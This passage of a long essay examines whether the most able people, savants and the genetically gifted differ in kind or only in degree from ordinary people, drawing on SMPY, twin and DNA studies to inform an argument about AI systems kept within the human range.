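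Even a high score would be hard to interpret. Famous landmarks appear in thousands of photographs, which an artist could have seen before the flight, and an artist can remember a façade with 20 identical floors as one floor and a number. Wiltshire has also drawn buildings since early childhood and went to art school, and that kind of expertise can make a memory look photographic when it isn't. Chess masters can reconstruct a real position after looking at it for five seconds, but they do little better than beginners when the pieces are placed at random, because they remember familiar patterns rather than individual squares. Drawing a virtual city of irregular, invented buildings would be a similar test for an artist.

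Nobody seems to have given experienced architectural artists the same flight and deadline either. The published evidence therefore doesn't settle whether Wiltshire's drawings reflect a very unusual visual memory or decades of practice by a gifted artist.

### Prime numbers and lightning sums

In *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985), the neurologist Oliver Sacks writes that when a box of matches fell on the floor, both calendar twins at once called out "111", the correct number. He also describes the twins trading six-digit prime numbers for pleasure. A prime is a whole number above 1 that divides evenly only by 1 and itself. Sacks says that he joined in with the help of a book of primes, and that the twins were soon exchanging numbers of up to 20 digits, although his book only went up to ten digits.

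Testing a 20-digit number by hand could involve trying billions of possible divisors, and the twins couldn't reliably do simple sums. If the story were true, they would be among the best candidates for a qualitatively new ability. But in 2007 the psychologist Makoto Yamaguchi pointed out that there are more than 400 million ten-digit primes, far too many for any book to list, and Sacks could not produce the book. Yamaguchi also doubted that anyone could have seen 111 falling matches clearly enough to count them. In December 2025 the journalist Rachel Aviv reported in *The New Yorker* that Sacks had admitted in his private journals to inventing some details in his case histories. The story deserves very little weight because no one else documented the twins' primes.

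Better-documented feats usually have shortcuts. Rieznik and colleagues discuss a calculating prodigy who gave the sines of angles to ten decimal places for one group of researchers. He could have done it by memorising 91 numbers, one for each whole degree from 0 to 90, and deriving the rest from them. For another group, he gave the third and fourth digits of large powers, which he could have done with a memorised table of 990 two-digit numbers. Rieznik and colleagues don't prove that he used such tables, but a trained memoriser could easily learn one that size.

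Some direct evidence suggests that Daniel Tammet, a British savant famous for reciting 22,514 digits of pi, used a shortcut when he divided 13 by 97 in his head to many decimal places. Fractions with a denominator of 97 all repeat the same cycle of 96 digits from different starting points, so a performer can memorise the cycle once and use it for any of them. Ronald Doerfler, himself a mental calculator, reasoned that someone reciting from memory would slow down between memorised chunks, and the timing of Tammet's answer fitted that pattern. Tammet attributes his abilities to an epileptic seizure in early childhood and has described numbers as shapes in a landscape, but Doerfler thinks ordinary memorisation is a much more likely explanation.

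Some feats of calculation can be done with ordinary arithmetic. In the eighteenth century, somebody asked Thomas Fuller how many seconds a man had lived if he was 70 years, 17 days and 12 hours old. After 90 seconds, Fuller answered 2,210,500,800, which is correct and allows for 17 leap years. The sum requires a few multiplications and a good memory for intermediate results. Minati and Sigala cite an experiment in which two students practised multiplication for at least 175 hours over three years. They became much faster, partly by remembering intermediate results better and partly by finding more efficient methods.

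### Why only some people become savants

Practice explains how a person could acquire most of these skills, but not why so few people want to. To find out why, Hughes and colleagues gave questionnaires to 44 autistic people with savant skills, 36 autistic people without them, and 31 people who were neither autistic nor savants. Compared with the other autistic people, the savants reported greater sensory sensitivity, stronger technical and spatial interests, and more interest in working out how systems follow rules. They also scored higher on a scale that combines excessive worry with a need to get things "just right". The two autistic groups did not differ in social or communication skills, which counts against an older theory that savants find time to practise because they pay less attention to other people.

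These are mostly differences in what people notice and care about, so they fit the practice theory well. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Hughes and colleagues classed people as savants if they said they had a talent beyond the abilities of the general population, and did not test those talents. Also, not all studies find that savants are more obsessive. Researchers gave a questionnaire to the parents of 125 autistic children and young adults, then examined three exceptionally skilled people in detail. They found that the skills were associated with highly focused attention and superior working memory, but not with greater obsessiveness.

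*Defining the clinical and cognitive phenotype of child savants* (2017) also reports "highly superior working memory" in children with savant skills, and better analytic skills than other children. The working memory result bears more directly on the settings theory, because working memory is a parameter. Judging by Chase and Ericsson's student, practising one skill does little for working memory in general, so the advantage was probably there before the skill. But a larger working memory would help someone learn almost anything, so it doesn't explain why a child learns calendars rather than chemistry.

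Absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison, is a stronger case for unusual settings. Twelve of the 44 savants in the questionnaire study said they had it, while estimates for the general population are often around one in 10,000. Psychologists long believed that adults could not learn it however hard they practised, which would have made it a good example of an ability that depends on how a brain is set up. But when Ayako Sakakibara trained 24 Japanese children aged two to six, all 22 who finished the course acquired it. The obvious explanation is that young brains learn about sound differently, and that few people get the right training before the difference fades.

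Recent work has weakened the case that adults cannot acquire absolute pitch. In 2025 Yetta Wong and colleagues trained 12 adult musicians for about 21 hours over eight weeks. On average the musicians learned to name seven of the twelve notes quickly and with at least 90% accuracy, and two of them learned all twelve. The age at which training starts still seems to make a big difference to how easily people learn. Absolute pitch therefore remains good evidence that a change in a brain's readiness to learn can make a skill easy for some people to acquire while most others struggle, but it is no longer good evidence that the others can't acquire the skill at all.

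### Skills that follow a change in the brain

Years of earlier practice are less likely to explain a skill that first appears after an illness or injury. In 1998, the neurologist Bruce Miller and colleagues reported that five patients had developed artistic talent during frontotemporal dementia, a disease that destroys tissue at the front and sides of the brain. In 2000, they compared 12 patients whose musical or visual abilities had appeared or survived despite the disease with 46 other patients. The 12 did better on visual tasks and worse on verbal ones, and nine of them had more damage on the left side of the brain. A 2023 study of the records of 689 people with frontotemporal dementia and related conditions found new visual creativity in only 17, or 2.5%.

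Scientific American's *Where do Savant Skills Come From?* attributes to Treffert the theory that damage to the left half of the brain causes intact areas elsewhere to take over, releasing dormant abilities. Treffert acknowledges that the damage is not always on the left. Practice could also explain the patients' new work, without any dormant abilities. Some of them painted compulsively, repeating the same subjects, and people who paint every day tend to improve. A disease that removes inhibitions or other interests could produce new artists by making them practise. The patients' pictures can be striking, but trained painters produce comparable ones.

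The same problem affects many cases that follow a sudden injury. In 2005 Mark Lythgoe and colleagues described a builder with no previous interest in art who began to write poetry and paint obsessively after a brain haemorrhage. The injury changed what he wanted to do, but it is less clear that it gave him a talent. Orlando Serrell, who was hit on the head by a baseball when he was ten, is said to know the weekday and the weather for every day since the accident. That would be a change in memory rather than in motivation, but nobody measured his memory beforehand.

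*Savant syndrome*, an encyclopedia article, cites up to 50 reported cases of acquired or sudden savant syndrome. Tens of millions of people injure their heads every year, so even if all 50 cases are genuine, head injury almost never causes the syndrome. A precise change to the right part of the brain might still cause it reliably, and some researchers have tried to produce such a change.

The physicist Allan Snyder believed that everyone has savant skills and that higher-level thinking normally hides them. *The Inner Savant* (Smolka and Fox, 2002) presents his theory and suggests that readers could probably multiply 147,631,789 by 23,674 in their heads. In 2006, Snyder and colleagues used magnetic pulses to suppress activity in the left anterior temporal lobe of 12 volunteers, who then guessed how many dots had flashed on a screen. Ten guessed more accurately just after the pulses, and eight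 of those ten got worse again as the effect wore off. In 2004, a separate Australian group had tested 17 people on a range of savant-like tasks and found improvements in only five.

In 2012 Richard Chi and Snyder reported a more dramatic result with weak electric currents. They used the nine-dot problem, in which people must join a three-by-three square of dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen. Almost everyone fails, because it doesn't occur to them that the lines can extend beyond the square. Nobody solved it before stimulation or with a sham treatment, but 14 of the 33 people who received the current did. Neither this result nor the dot-counting one seems to have had a large independent replication, and the results of small brain-stimulation experiments have often failed to replicate.

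Even if the nine-dot result is correct, the current did not enable anyone to do something that other people can't. A person who has seen the solution can draw it in a few seconds, and some people find it without help if they persist. But the result would mean that a mild, temporary change to a brain could raise the success rate on a hard problem, within a fixed time, from zero to more than 40%. For the safety argument, that could matter nearly as much as a new ability.

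### What the skills cost

Many savants are severely disabled. Peek needed help with everyday tasks such as dressing. Nadia, an autistic girl whom the psychologist Lorna Selfe studied in the 1970s, drew lifelike horses when she was very young and could barely speak, but drew less well as she acquired language. Her case started a long debate about whether savants give up language and social skills in exchange for their talents. Shereshevsky had few disabilities, but he found faces hard to recognise because every change of expression made them look new to him. Words also set off images that often distracted him from what the words meant.

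Most savant skills seem unlikely to depend on disability. If they did, a designer could not easily have the skill without the disability. YV is one of the fastest calendar calculators ever tested, and Minati and Sigala found nothing unusual about his social life or brain anatomy. Among autistic people, those with special abilities tend to have milder autistic traits or better social skills than the others, according to *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences*. We would expect the opposite if people simply gained talent by losing social ability. Disability may instead make savants seem more common than they are, because an unusual skill, such as reciting train timetables, attracts more attention in someone who struggles with everyday tasks.

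Peek's memory may be an exception. Forgetting the exact words of a text might help people retain its meaning, in which case a brain that kept all the words would understand less. Peek did have trouble with metaphors and abstract ideas, but he had so many abnormalities that nobody can say which improved his memory and which only disabled him. His missing corpus callosum can't have been enough to produce his memory, because about one person in 4,000 is born without one and hardly any of them remember books as he did. Surgeons have also cut the corpus callosum in many people with severe epilepsy without giving them remarkable memories.

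Peek is therefore the savant who comes closest to having had a qualitatively new ability. No known technique or amount of practice would enable someone else to absorb thousands of books at reading speed. Whether this was a new kind of ability depends on how finely one divides tasks into kinds, since everyone remembers something of what they read. The question is harder to settle because it is unclear how much he remembered word for word. Peek was also human, so if designers define the human range by the most extreme values found in people, they would have to allow a machine a memory like his, even without his disabilities.

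## How far do the ablest people exceed everyone else?

Savants excel in one narrow field, but most of the abilities that matter for the safety argument are broader, such as reasoning with words and numbers. These abilities are hard to measure in people at the upper edge of the human range, because ordinary tests have too few difficult questions. Two 12-year-olds who get everything right on a school maths test receive the same score, even if one of them could also have passed a test for 17-year-olds.

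In 1971 Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY). It gave the SAT, a college entrance test that American students usually take near the end of high school, to 12- and 13-year-olds who had scored in the top few per cent on their schools' standard tests. Their scores varied about as widely as the older students', so the SAT could separate children who had looked alike on easier tests. According to Nature (2016), researchers had by then tracked some 5,000 of them over 45 years, which made SMPY the longest-running current survey of gifted children.

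The ablest group in the study consists of 320 people who scored at least 700 out of 800 in maths or 630 in the verbal section before they turned 13. *Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) estimates that about one child in 10,000 reaches either mark. Most of the 320 were much better at one subject than the other. The largest subgroup, 185 children, averaged 729 in maths but only 473 in the verbal section. That verbal score is well above the talent-search average of about 370 but far below the 630 cutoff.

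Lubinski and colleagues also estimated the group's average IQ at 186, but this figure is much less reliable. They assumed that a combined SAT score of 800 marked the top 1% in general intelligence, and added one SD of IQ for every 141 points above that. But 141 points was the SD among the children in the talent search, who came from roughly the top 3% and so differed from one another much less than children in general do. The method therefore exaggerates how far the highest scorers are from everyone else. If IQ follows a bell curve, about one person in 26 million reaches 186 on the scale they used. Only about 14 million American children reached the right age during the four years of the search, so we would expect at most one such child, whereas an average of 186 implies about 160. The cut-offs establish only that each child was about 3.7 SD above average in mathematical or verbal reasoning.

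### What became of the top 1 in 10,000

By age 23, many of these people had also reached the limit of the next test, the GRE, an entrance test for graduate school. Of the 125 who reported their scores on the mathematical part, 86 had the maximum of 800. Of the 122 who reported all three parts, 14 had the highest possible total, which about one test-taker in 5,000 achieves.

Lubinski and colleagues wrote that the participants were pursuing doctorates at more than 50 times the normal rate. This overstates the difference, because it compares the 56% who had a doctorate or intended to get one with the 1% of the population who had one. In 2013, Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported what the same group had achieved by age 38. Vanderbilt University's *Scary Smart* (2014) describes their study as the largest scientific study of the profoundly gifted up to then. *When Lightning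 Strikes Twice* (Makel, Kell and colleagues, 2016) looked at 259 equally gifted people whom Duke University had identified as children. The table gives results for both groups, as reported in *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021), alongside those for an older SMPY group from the top 1 in 100.

| Achievement | SMPY, top 1 in 10,000, age 38 | Duke, top 1 in 10,000, age 40 | SMPY, top 1 in 100, about age 50 | General population |
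|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% | 30% | under 2% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| At least one book | 3% | 2% | 2% | 0.9% |

The Duke group's results are similar, which suggests that the first group's success was not peculiar to one programme. Both groups did far better than the general population but only moderately better than the top 1 in 100, even allowing for the older group's extra ten years. They were up to one and a half times as likely as the top 1 in 100 to have a doctorate and roughly two to three times as likely to have a patent. These measures understate the gap, since they count an average chemist with one minor patent the same as the member of the Duke group who has 43.

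It is also unclear how much of the success came from ability alone. Schools had let 95% of the SMPY participants move ahead, for example by skipping a year or taking university courses early. Lubinski and colleagues had no control group, and they acknowledge that equally able children without these opportunities might not have done as well. Parents who enter a 12-year-old for a university entrance test probably help in other ways too.

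### Does extra ability stop mattering?

In *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, Stewart-Williams disputes the "well known and well loved" idea that higher intelligence brings no further achievement beyond a certain point, usually put at an IQ of 120. If the idea were true, the ablest people would score far above other clever people on tests but achieve little more than those people.

Lubinski and Benbow describe how researchers divided more than 2,300 SMPY participants, all from the top 1% of ability, into quarters by their SAT scores at 13 and compared their careers more than 25 years later. The top quarter were much more likely than the bottom quarter to have doctorates, patents, scientific publications and incomes in the top 5%. Similar differences remained after researchers accounted for education level and university quality. Robertson, Smeets and colleagues also conclude in *Beyond the Threshold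 Hypothesis* (2010) that ability differences within the top 1% continue to matter decades later.

Lubinski and Benbow blame earlier findings of a threshold on poor study design. If a test can't measure IQs above 130, people at 135 and 165 get the same score, so researchers can't tell whether the higher group achieves more. The achievement being measured also has to be hard enough to separate the groups. Nearly everyone in the top 1% can finish school, so measuring school completion would make the extra ability look useless.

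Robertson and colleagues found that people's level of ability predicts how much they achieve, while their relative strengths in maths, language and spatial reasoning predict the field they achieve it in. Among the top 1 in 10,000, for example, people with a marked strength in maths had 76% of their classifiable achievements in science and technology, and strongly verbal people had 65% of theirs in the humanities and arts.

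### Prodigies and late developers

Selecting children by high test scores still misses many of the most successful adults. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 gifted children, most of them Californian. He rejected William Shockley and Luis Alvarez because their scores were too low, but both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. None of the children he accepted won a Nobel prize. Lubinski and colleagues argue that Terman's test was highly verbal, and that a maths test would most likely have let both men in. A simpler explanation is that Nobel prizes are rare, and even if very high scorers are much more likely to win one, most winners can come from the far larger number of people who score slightly lower.

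*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews data on more than 34,000 top adult performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates and the world's best chess players. It reports that exceptional young performers and exceptional adults are nearly 90% different people.

In Olympic sports, 18% of international-level juniors went on to compete at that level as adults, and 28% of international-level adults had done so as juniors. This means that for every 100 international-level adults there were about 156 international-level juniors, and 28 people were in both groups, or 12% of the 228 different people in all. That 12% is easy to misread, because international-level juniors still had about 49 times the odds of other young athletes of reaching international level as adults. Most international-level adults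 come from the other young athletes because international-level juniors make up less than 1% of all young athletes.

Some of the review's other figures partly reflect the sizes of the groups compared. Güllich and colleagues report that the top 1% of children in cognitive ability and the top 5% of earners in their thirties are 99% different people. But the second group is five times as large as the first, so the overlap could not exceed 20% even if every child in the top 1% became a top earner.

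More surprisingly, the review also found that the very best adults had often done worse in their youth than those just below them. Chess players who had ranked in the world's top three were rated 48 points higher at their peak than those whose best ranking was fourth to tenth, but 62 points lower at age 14. The comparison includes only 24 players, but Nobel laureates similarly had less impact early in their careers than nominees who never won.

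Selection could explain this. If people reach the top through some combination of early skill and later improvement, those who were weaker at 14 must have improved unusually fast to get there. Among people at the top, early skill may therefore look useless or even harmful. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) compares this to short basketball players, who seem to do pretty well in the NBA. Height is a huge advantage in basketball, so a short man has to be exceptional in other ways to get into the league. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes Michel Nivard making the same objection, and *Studying the Best Can Mislead* supports it with simulations and with data on chess players and athletes.

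Güllich and colleagues reply to two related objections, that top performers vary too little to compare and that extreme scores tend to move towards the average. They argue that neither could make the relationship between early and adult performance negative. But selecting people for their success can make it negative, so their data don't show that a slow start helps anyone. The finding that most prodigies do not become adult stars is much firmer. Testing a humanlike mind that is still learning is likely to involve a similar problem, because an average early score may be a poor guide to the highest level the mind will reach.

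### Output has a longer tail than ability

People's achievements differ far more than their test scores do. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) examined 198 samples containing 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. It measured performance by counting things like publications, awards, re-elections and wins, according to SHRM, an association for human resources managers. Quartz reports that 94% of the groups did not fit the bell curve, and O'Boyle and Aguinis argue that a power law describes performance better.

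Under a power law, the share of people above a given level falls by the same factor each time the level doubles. If the factor is four, then a quarter of the scientists with at least 10 papers have at least 20, and one in 16 has at least 40. If output instead followed a bell curve with an average of 10 papers and a standard deviation of 5, only about one scientist in a billion would have at least 40.

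James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett replied in 2014 that the long tails came largely from the choice of measures. Most actors never receive a major award, for instance, so counting awards can't distinguish between most of them. Beck and his colleagues found that performance comes much closer to a bell curve when researchers include everyone in a job and measure what people do rather than rare results.

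Both sides could be right, because small differences in ability can produce large differences in output. A sprinter who is 1% faster than every rival may win nearly every race. Shockley, one of the two physicists Terman turned down, studied tenfold gaps in researchers' output in 1957 and suggested another way they could arise. He proposed that publishing a paper requires about eight separate abilities, such as choosing a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and persisting through the writing, and that their effects multiply. Someone a third better than a colleague at each of the eight would then produce about ten times as much, since (4/3)⁸ is about 10. Someone 50% better at each would produce nearly 26 times as much.

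Early success also brings opportunities that lead to more success. In 2018 Thijs Bol and colleagues compared young Dutch scientists who had narrowly won a grant with others who had narrowly missed one. The two groups had almost identical review scores, but the winners received more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years. In a 2006 experiment, Matthew Salganik and colleagues let about 14,000 people download songs by unknown bands. They divided some of the participants into eight groups and showed them how often others in their own group had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but otherwise a song could be a hit in one group and a failure in another.

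The economy also affects how much more the top performers produce. *Star Performers in Twenty-First Century Organizations* (Aguinis and O'Boyle, 2014) attributes the emergence of star performers to changes in the nature of work. A good teacher in a classroom reaches 30 pupils, whereas a slightly better one who records lessons may reach millions. The long tail of output is therefore poor evidence that a few people have enormously greater mental powers. But an AI system somewhat better than a person at each stage of research could likewise produce many times as much, even if each of its abilities stayed close to the human range.

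### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky thinks people exaggerate the differences between humans. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* explains that Yudkowsky puts the average person and Einstein at almost the same point on a scale of intelligence, because their brains are so similar compared with those of other animals. Most people imagine the step between them to be about as large as the step from a mouse to a chimpanzee. On Yudkowsky's scale, an AI system that had taken years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might pass from average human to genius within a day.

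Grace objects that machines have usually taken decades to cross the human range. The Elo system rates chess players by their results, and AI Impacts puts a beginner at about 800 and the world champion at about 2800. A player's expected score against an opponent rated *d* points higher is 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. At a gap of 400 points, the weaker player should score about one point in 11 games. At 2,000 points, the gap between the beginner and the champion, the weaker player should score about one point in 100,000 games, if the formula holds that far. Chess programs took roughly 40 years to climb from 1300 to 2800. Draughts programs took about as long to get from respectable amateur to world class, and Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. Grace (2015) adds in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* that backgammon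 took about two decades.

These histories show that in some games the best people are very far ahead of beginners. They are less useful for measuring how wide the human range is, because the time machines take to cross it also depends on how quickly computers improve and how hard engineers try. Grace notes that chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points each time hardware power doubled. At that rate, going from 1300 to 2800 takes 25 to 50 doublings, so a program that improved only through faster hardware could spend decades in the human range.

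Grace also roughly estimates how much a humanlike design would gain from being larger. Brain size has an SD of about 10%, so a doubling is about 7 SD on a logarithmic scale. If the correlation of about one third between brain size and intelligence held over that whole range, a doubling would raise intelligence by around 2 SD, or about 300 Elo points by Grace's conversion. Five doublings would then match the improvement that took chess programs 40 years. Grace describes each of these correlations as problematic, and a weak correlation among ordinary brains may not hold for a brain twice the usual size. Still, the estimate is a reason to expect that a machine with a humanlike design could improve much faster than a chess program.

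Programs had already improved quickly at Go by the time Slate Star Codex discussed the dispute. Until late 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, and in March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. More recent systems have crossed the human range on some tests within months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it reported that humans could solve all the test's game-like puzzles, while leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. On the older ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and Astra scored 95.8% eighteen months later.

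So nobody can now rely on decades of warning between the first competent system and one that outperforms everybody. But the new results don't prove that Yudkowsky's picture is right, because the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 are ones that people can solve. A rise from 1% to 100% mostly measures the distance from failure to human competence, and is little evidence of the distance from an ordinary person to the ablest. Companies also spend far more on general AI than anyone ever spent on draughts.

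The dispute may have no single answer, because there is no agreed unit of intelligence. Slate Star Codex illustrates this with the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. It is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 units against 2). Choosing between ratios and differences also affects any comparison between Einstein and an average person.

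### The same things, more often

Almost everything the SMPY participants achieved, less able people also achieve. Some people outside the top 1% write books, take out patents and earn doctorates, but the top 1 in 10,000 do so more often and usually at a younger age. Those with perfect GRE scores correctly answered questions that other candidates also get right, but less consistently. This is good evidence that exceptional ability mostly consists of doing familiar kinds of things faster and more reliably.

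Original discovery is the most plausible exception. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100, according to AI Impacts. Even those who scored zero were probably much better at maths than most people, since they had chosen to take a notoriously hard exam. But many of them could follow the solutions afterwards, and they might have found some themselves given months rather than six hours. Einstein took about eight years to develop general relativity, which physics students now learn in a course or two. Nobody has tested on a useful scale how many of those students could have discovered it with unlimited time, or how many ordinary adults could learn it with enough teaching. If a discovery needs a long series of correct steps, a small advantage in reliability at each step may be enough to separate people who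 make it from people who never would.

The distinction between greater ability and a new kind of ability may not reassure a designer much. A world chess champion and a decent club player follow the same rules and look for the same kinds of threats, so the champion has no new kind of ability in any ordinary sense. But if they are rated 2800 and 1600, the club player should expect to score about one point in a thousand games against the champion. If designers allow a machine to match the best human at every task, the people supervising it will be closer to the club player than to the champion at most tasks.

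## Does extreme ability have the same genetic causes as ordinary ability?

Extremely able people mostly do familiar things better than others, but their ability might still come from something in their genes that most people lack. *Thinking positively* (Shakeshaft, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2015) contrasts two hypotheses. Under the continuity hypothesis, very able people have the same kinds of genetic variants as everyone else, but more of the favourable ones. Under the discontinuity hypothesis, their ability has a different cause, such as a rare variant with a large effect or an unusual combination of common variants.

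If continuity is right, genius comes from a great many slight adjustments, each with almost no effect alone. This fits the claim that modest changes don't produce new kinds of ability, but it leaves open how far someone with even more favourable variants could go. If one rare variant could make a genius, one small change to a humanlike mind might do the same, which would count against the claim. If genius instead required an unusual combination of variants, designers could test each setting separately and find nothing alarming, because the jump in ability would appear only when the right settings occurred together.

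### Twins and brothers

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar conditions, the greater similarity of identical twins must come from their genes. Doubling the difference between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations then gives a rough estimate of how heritable differences are across the whole range of ability. Researchers who study the gifted have to ask a slightly different question, because they want to know why the gifted as a group differ from everyone else.

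Haworth, Wright and colleagues (2009), in *A Twin Study of the Genetics of High Cognitive Ability*, combined data on 11,000 pairs of twins from Australia, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. They counted anyone in the top 15% as having high ability and looked at how often both twins qualified. Their model assumes that an underlying "liability" to high ability follows a bell curve, and that people qualify when their liability passes a threshold. The average correlation in liability was 0.79 for identical twins and 0.58 for fraternal twins, which gives a rough heritability estimate of 2 × (0.79 − 0.58), or 42%. The full model gave 50%, with a margin of error from 41% to 60%, compared with 55% for the whole range of ability.

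That is no sign of a difference, but two traits can be equally heritable without having a single gene in common. Shakeshaft and colleagues therefore used a method that also tests whether the same genes are involved, called DeFries–Fulker extremes analysis. They had test scores for 3 million Swedish men, whom the army had assessed at 18. The scores ran from one to nine, and the 5% of men who got a nine had IQs above about 125. These men averaged 1.98 SD above the mean, and their relatives were closer to it:

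| Relative of a man in the top 5% | Average distance above the mean | Equivalent IQ | Share also in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twin | 1.39 SD | 121 | 45% |
| Fraternal twin | 0.95 SD | 114 | 25% |
| Brother who was not a twin | 0.81 SD | 112 | 21% |

The high scorers' identical twins had 70% of their advantage over the average (1.39 ÷ 1.98), and their fraternal twins had 48%. Doubling the difference gives a genetic share of 44%, and the full model gave 40%, so genes account for a little under half of the gap between the top group and the average. Many of the relatives who missed the top group were still well above average, whereas they would tend to be average if the genes behind high scores had nothing to do with ordinary scores.

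The brothers' scores also varied less than the general population's, with an SD 81% as large, which is hard to reconcile with a single powerful gene. If most high scorers owed their position to one gene, and a single copy was enough, about half of their brothers would have inherited it and scored near the top, while the other half would have been scattered around the average. The brothers' scores would then have varied more than the general population's.

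Both studies also estimated that the environment twins share matters somewhat more for high ability than for ability across the whole range (28% against 21% in the first study, and 36% against 22% in the second). Neither difference is statistically reliable, but if they are real, a good home matters slightly more for reaching the top group than for differences across the whole range.

The main weakness is that the top group includes one person in 20, so most of its members are not geniuses. If one person in 1,000 had a gene for brilliance, those people would make up only 2% of the top group, and the averages would hardly change. Twin studies can't go much further up the scale because there are too few twins with such high scores. Shakeshaft and colleagues calculate that a country of 80 million people would contain only about 200 pairs of twins in the top 1 in 4,000.

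### DNA from the highest scorers

Studies that examine DNA directly don't need twins, so they can include people with much rarer levels of ability. In *A genome-wide analysis of putative functional and exonic variation*, Spain, Pedroso and colleagues (2015) recruited 1,409 people from roughly the top 3 in 10,000, who had taken college entrance tests at age 12 through Duke University's talent search. The researchers put their average IQ at 176, but they used the same conversion from SAT scores that exaggerated the IQs of the SMPY participants. On a bell curve, the top 3 in 10,000 begins at an IQ of about 151.

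Spain and colleagues compared these people with 3,253 ordinary Minnesotans at about 70,000 places where a variant changes a protein or how a cell assembles it. They found no variant with a reliable link to very high intelligence. The strongest candidate, in a gene called *PLXNB2*, would have explained only 0.16% of the variation, and the link did not replicate in two British samples. The study had an 80% chance of detecting any variant that explained more than about 0.15%, so it would probably have detected a common variant with a much larger effect. The researchers also added up the rare variants within each of 15,686 genes, and no gene stood out.

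Rare variants did differ between the two groups in one respect. Among rare variants with at least a weak link to group membership, those more common in the gifted outnumbered those more common in the controls by 3.4 to 1. Because the groups differed in size, chance alone would have produced a ratio of 6.4 to 1, so the gifted had fewer such variants than expected. Differences in ancestry could have distorted the result, but it fits Grace's suggestion that the most able people have better-built copies of an ordinary design, with fewer harmful mutations.

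None of this rules out a mutation that occurs in only one person or family. The researchers used a chip that detects variants from a prepared list, so it would have missed a mutation that nobody had seen before.

*A genome-wide association study for extremely high intelligence* (Delilah Zabaneh and colleagues, 2018) compared 1,238 people from the same extreme of the distribution with 8,172 controls. Common variants accounted for about 33% of the liability to extreme intelligence, and the genetic correlation with intelligence in the general population was 0.86. A genetic correlation of 1 would mean the same variants matter in the same proportions, and 0 would mean the two sets of influences are unrelated. Three variants near one gene passed the usual statistical threshold for a link to extreme intelligence, but studies of people in the normal range found no link between these variants and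 intelligence.

A correlation of 0.86 leaves some room for differences. Part of the shortfall may arise because a college entrance exam and an IQ test measure slightly different things. Spain and colleagues also suggest studying mathematical and verbal reasoning separately. Most of the top 1 in 10,000 in SMPY were far better at one than the other, and a variant that made people brilliant only at maths would be harder to detect in a mixed group. Geary (2025) similarly argues in *Intelligence in Multiple Dimensions* that people may reach the same general score through different combinations of strengths.

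In *Genetics and intelligence differences*, Robert Plomin and Ian Deary conclude that the genetic causes of high intelligence differ from those of ordinary intelligence in quantity, not in kind. The results support this conclusion, but Plomin is also an author of both twin studies and both DNA studies. The findings would be more reassuring if a group with no stake in the hypothesis replicated them.

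### Why the bottom of the range is different

Researchers have found a clear discontinuity at the low end of the scale. In *Discontinuity in the genetic and environmental causes of the intellectual disability spectrum*, Reichenberg, Cederlöf and colleagues (2016) analysed data on more than a million pairs of siblings from Sweden and Israel. Siblings of people in the lowest 3% scored about halfway between those people and the average. Mild disability therefore looks like the lower end of ordinary variation, much as high ability looks like the upper end.

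Severe disability, with an IQ of about 35 or less, doesn't follow this pattern. If it did, siblings of severely disabled people would have an average IQ of around 72. But the 400 Swedish siblings scored slightly above the national average, and the 297 Israeli siblings scored only about 5 points below the Israeli average. Reichenberg and colleagues call the siblings' scores indistinguishable from the population's. That isn't quite true of the Israeli siblings, but their gap is much smaller than ordinary inheritance would produce. Many cases seem to come from mutations that neither parent has, and others from events such as a lack of oxygen at birth.

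A genetic change can lower IQ a lot even when many people who carry it seem healthy. According to Neuroscience News' *Missing Gene Copy Leads to Twenty Five Point Drop in IQ*, researchers tested 700 members of families in which someone had a mutation on chromosome 16. They found that losing one short stretch of the chromosome lowered IQ by about 25 points. Having an extra copy of the stretch tends to lower IQ too.

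Nobody has found a mutation that reliably does the opposite. The closest candidate is a mutation found in a British family, in *RIMS1*, a gene that helps nerve cells release their chemical signals. In 2007 Sanjay Sisodiya and colleagues reported that family members with the mutation did unusually well on a range of cognitive tests. It also gradually destroys their sight. Algernon's law would predict this kind of drawback, but the evidence comes from only one family, and the researchers said they needed more before they could attribute the high scores to the gene.

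The asymmetry makes sense if a brain depends on thousands of parts working properly. Breaking any of them can cause serious harm, whereas improving one usually helps only until another limits performance. A random change to a humanlike mind is therefore much more likely to damage it than to make it brilliant, though designers can discard the failures.

Extreme ability is also harder to study than severe disability. Doctors can diagnose severe disability without a conscript's test score, which let Reichenberg and colleagues separate it from mild disability. Genius has no comparable diagnosis, so if a few very able people did have a distinct cause, they would be mixed in with a much larger group whose similar scores had ordinary causes.

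### Genius that does not run in families

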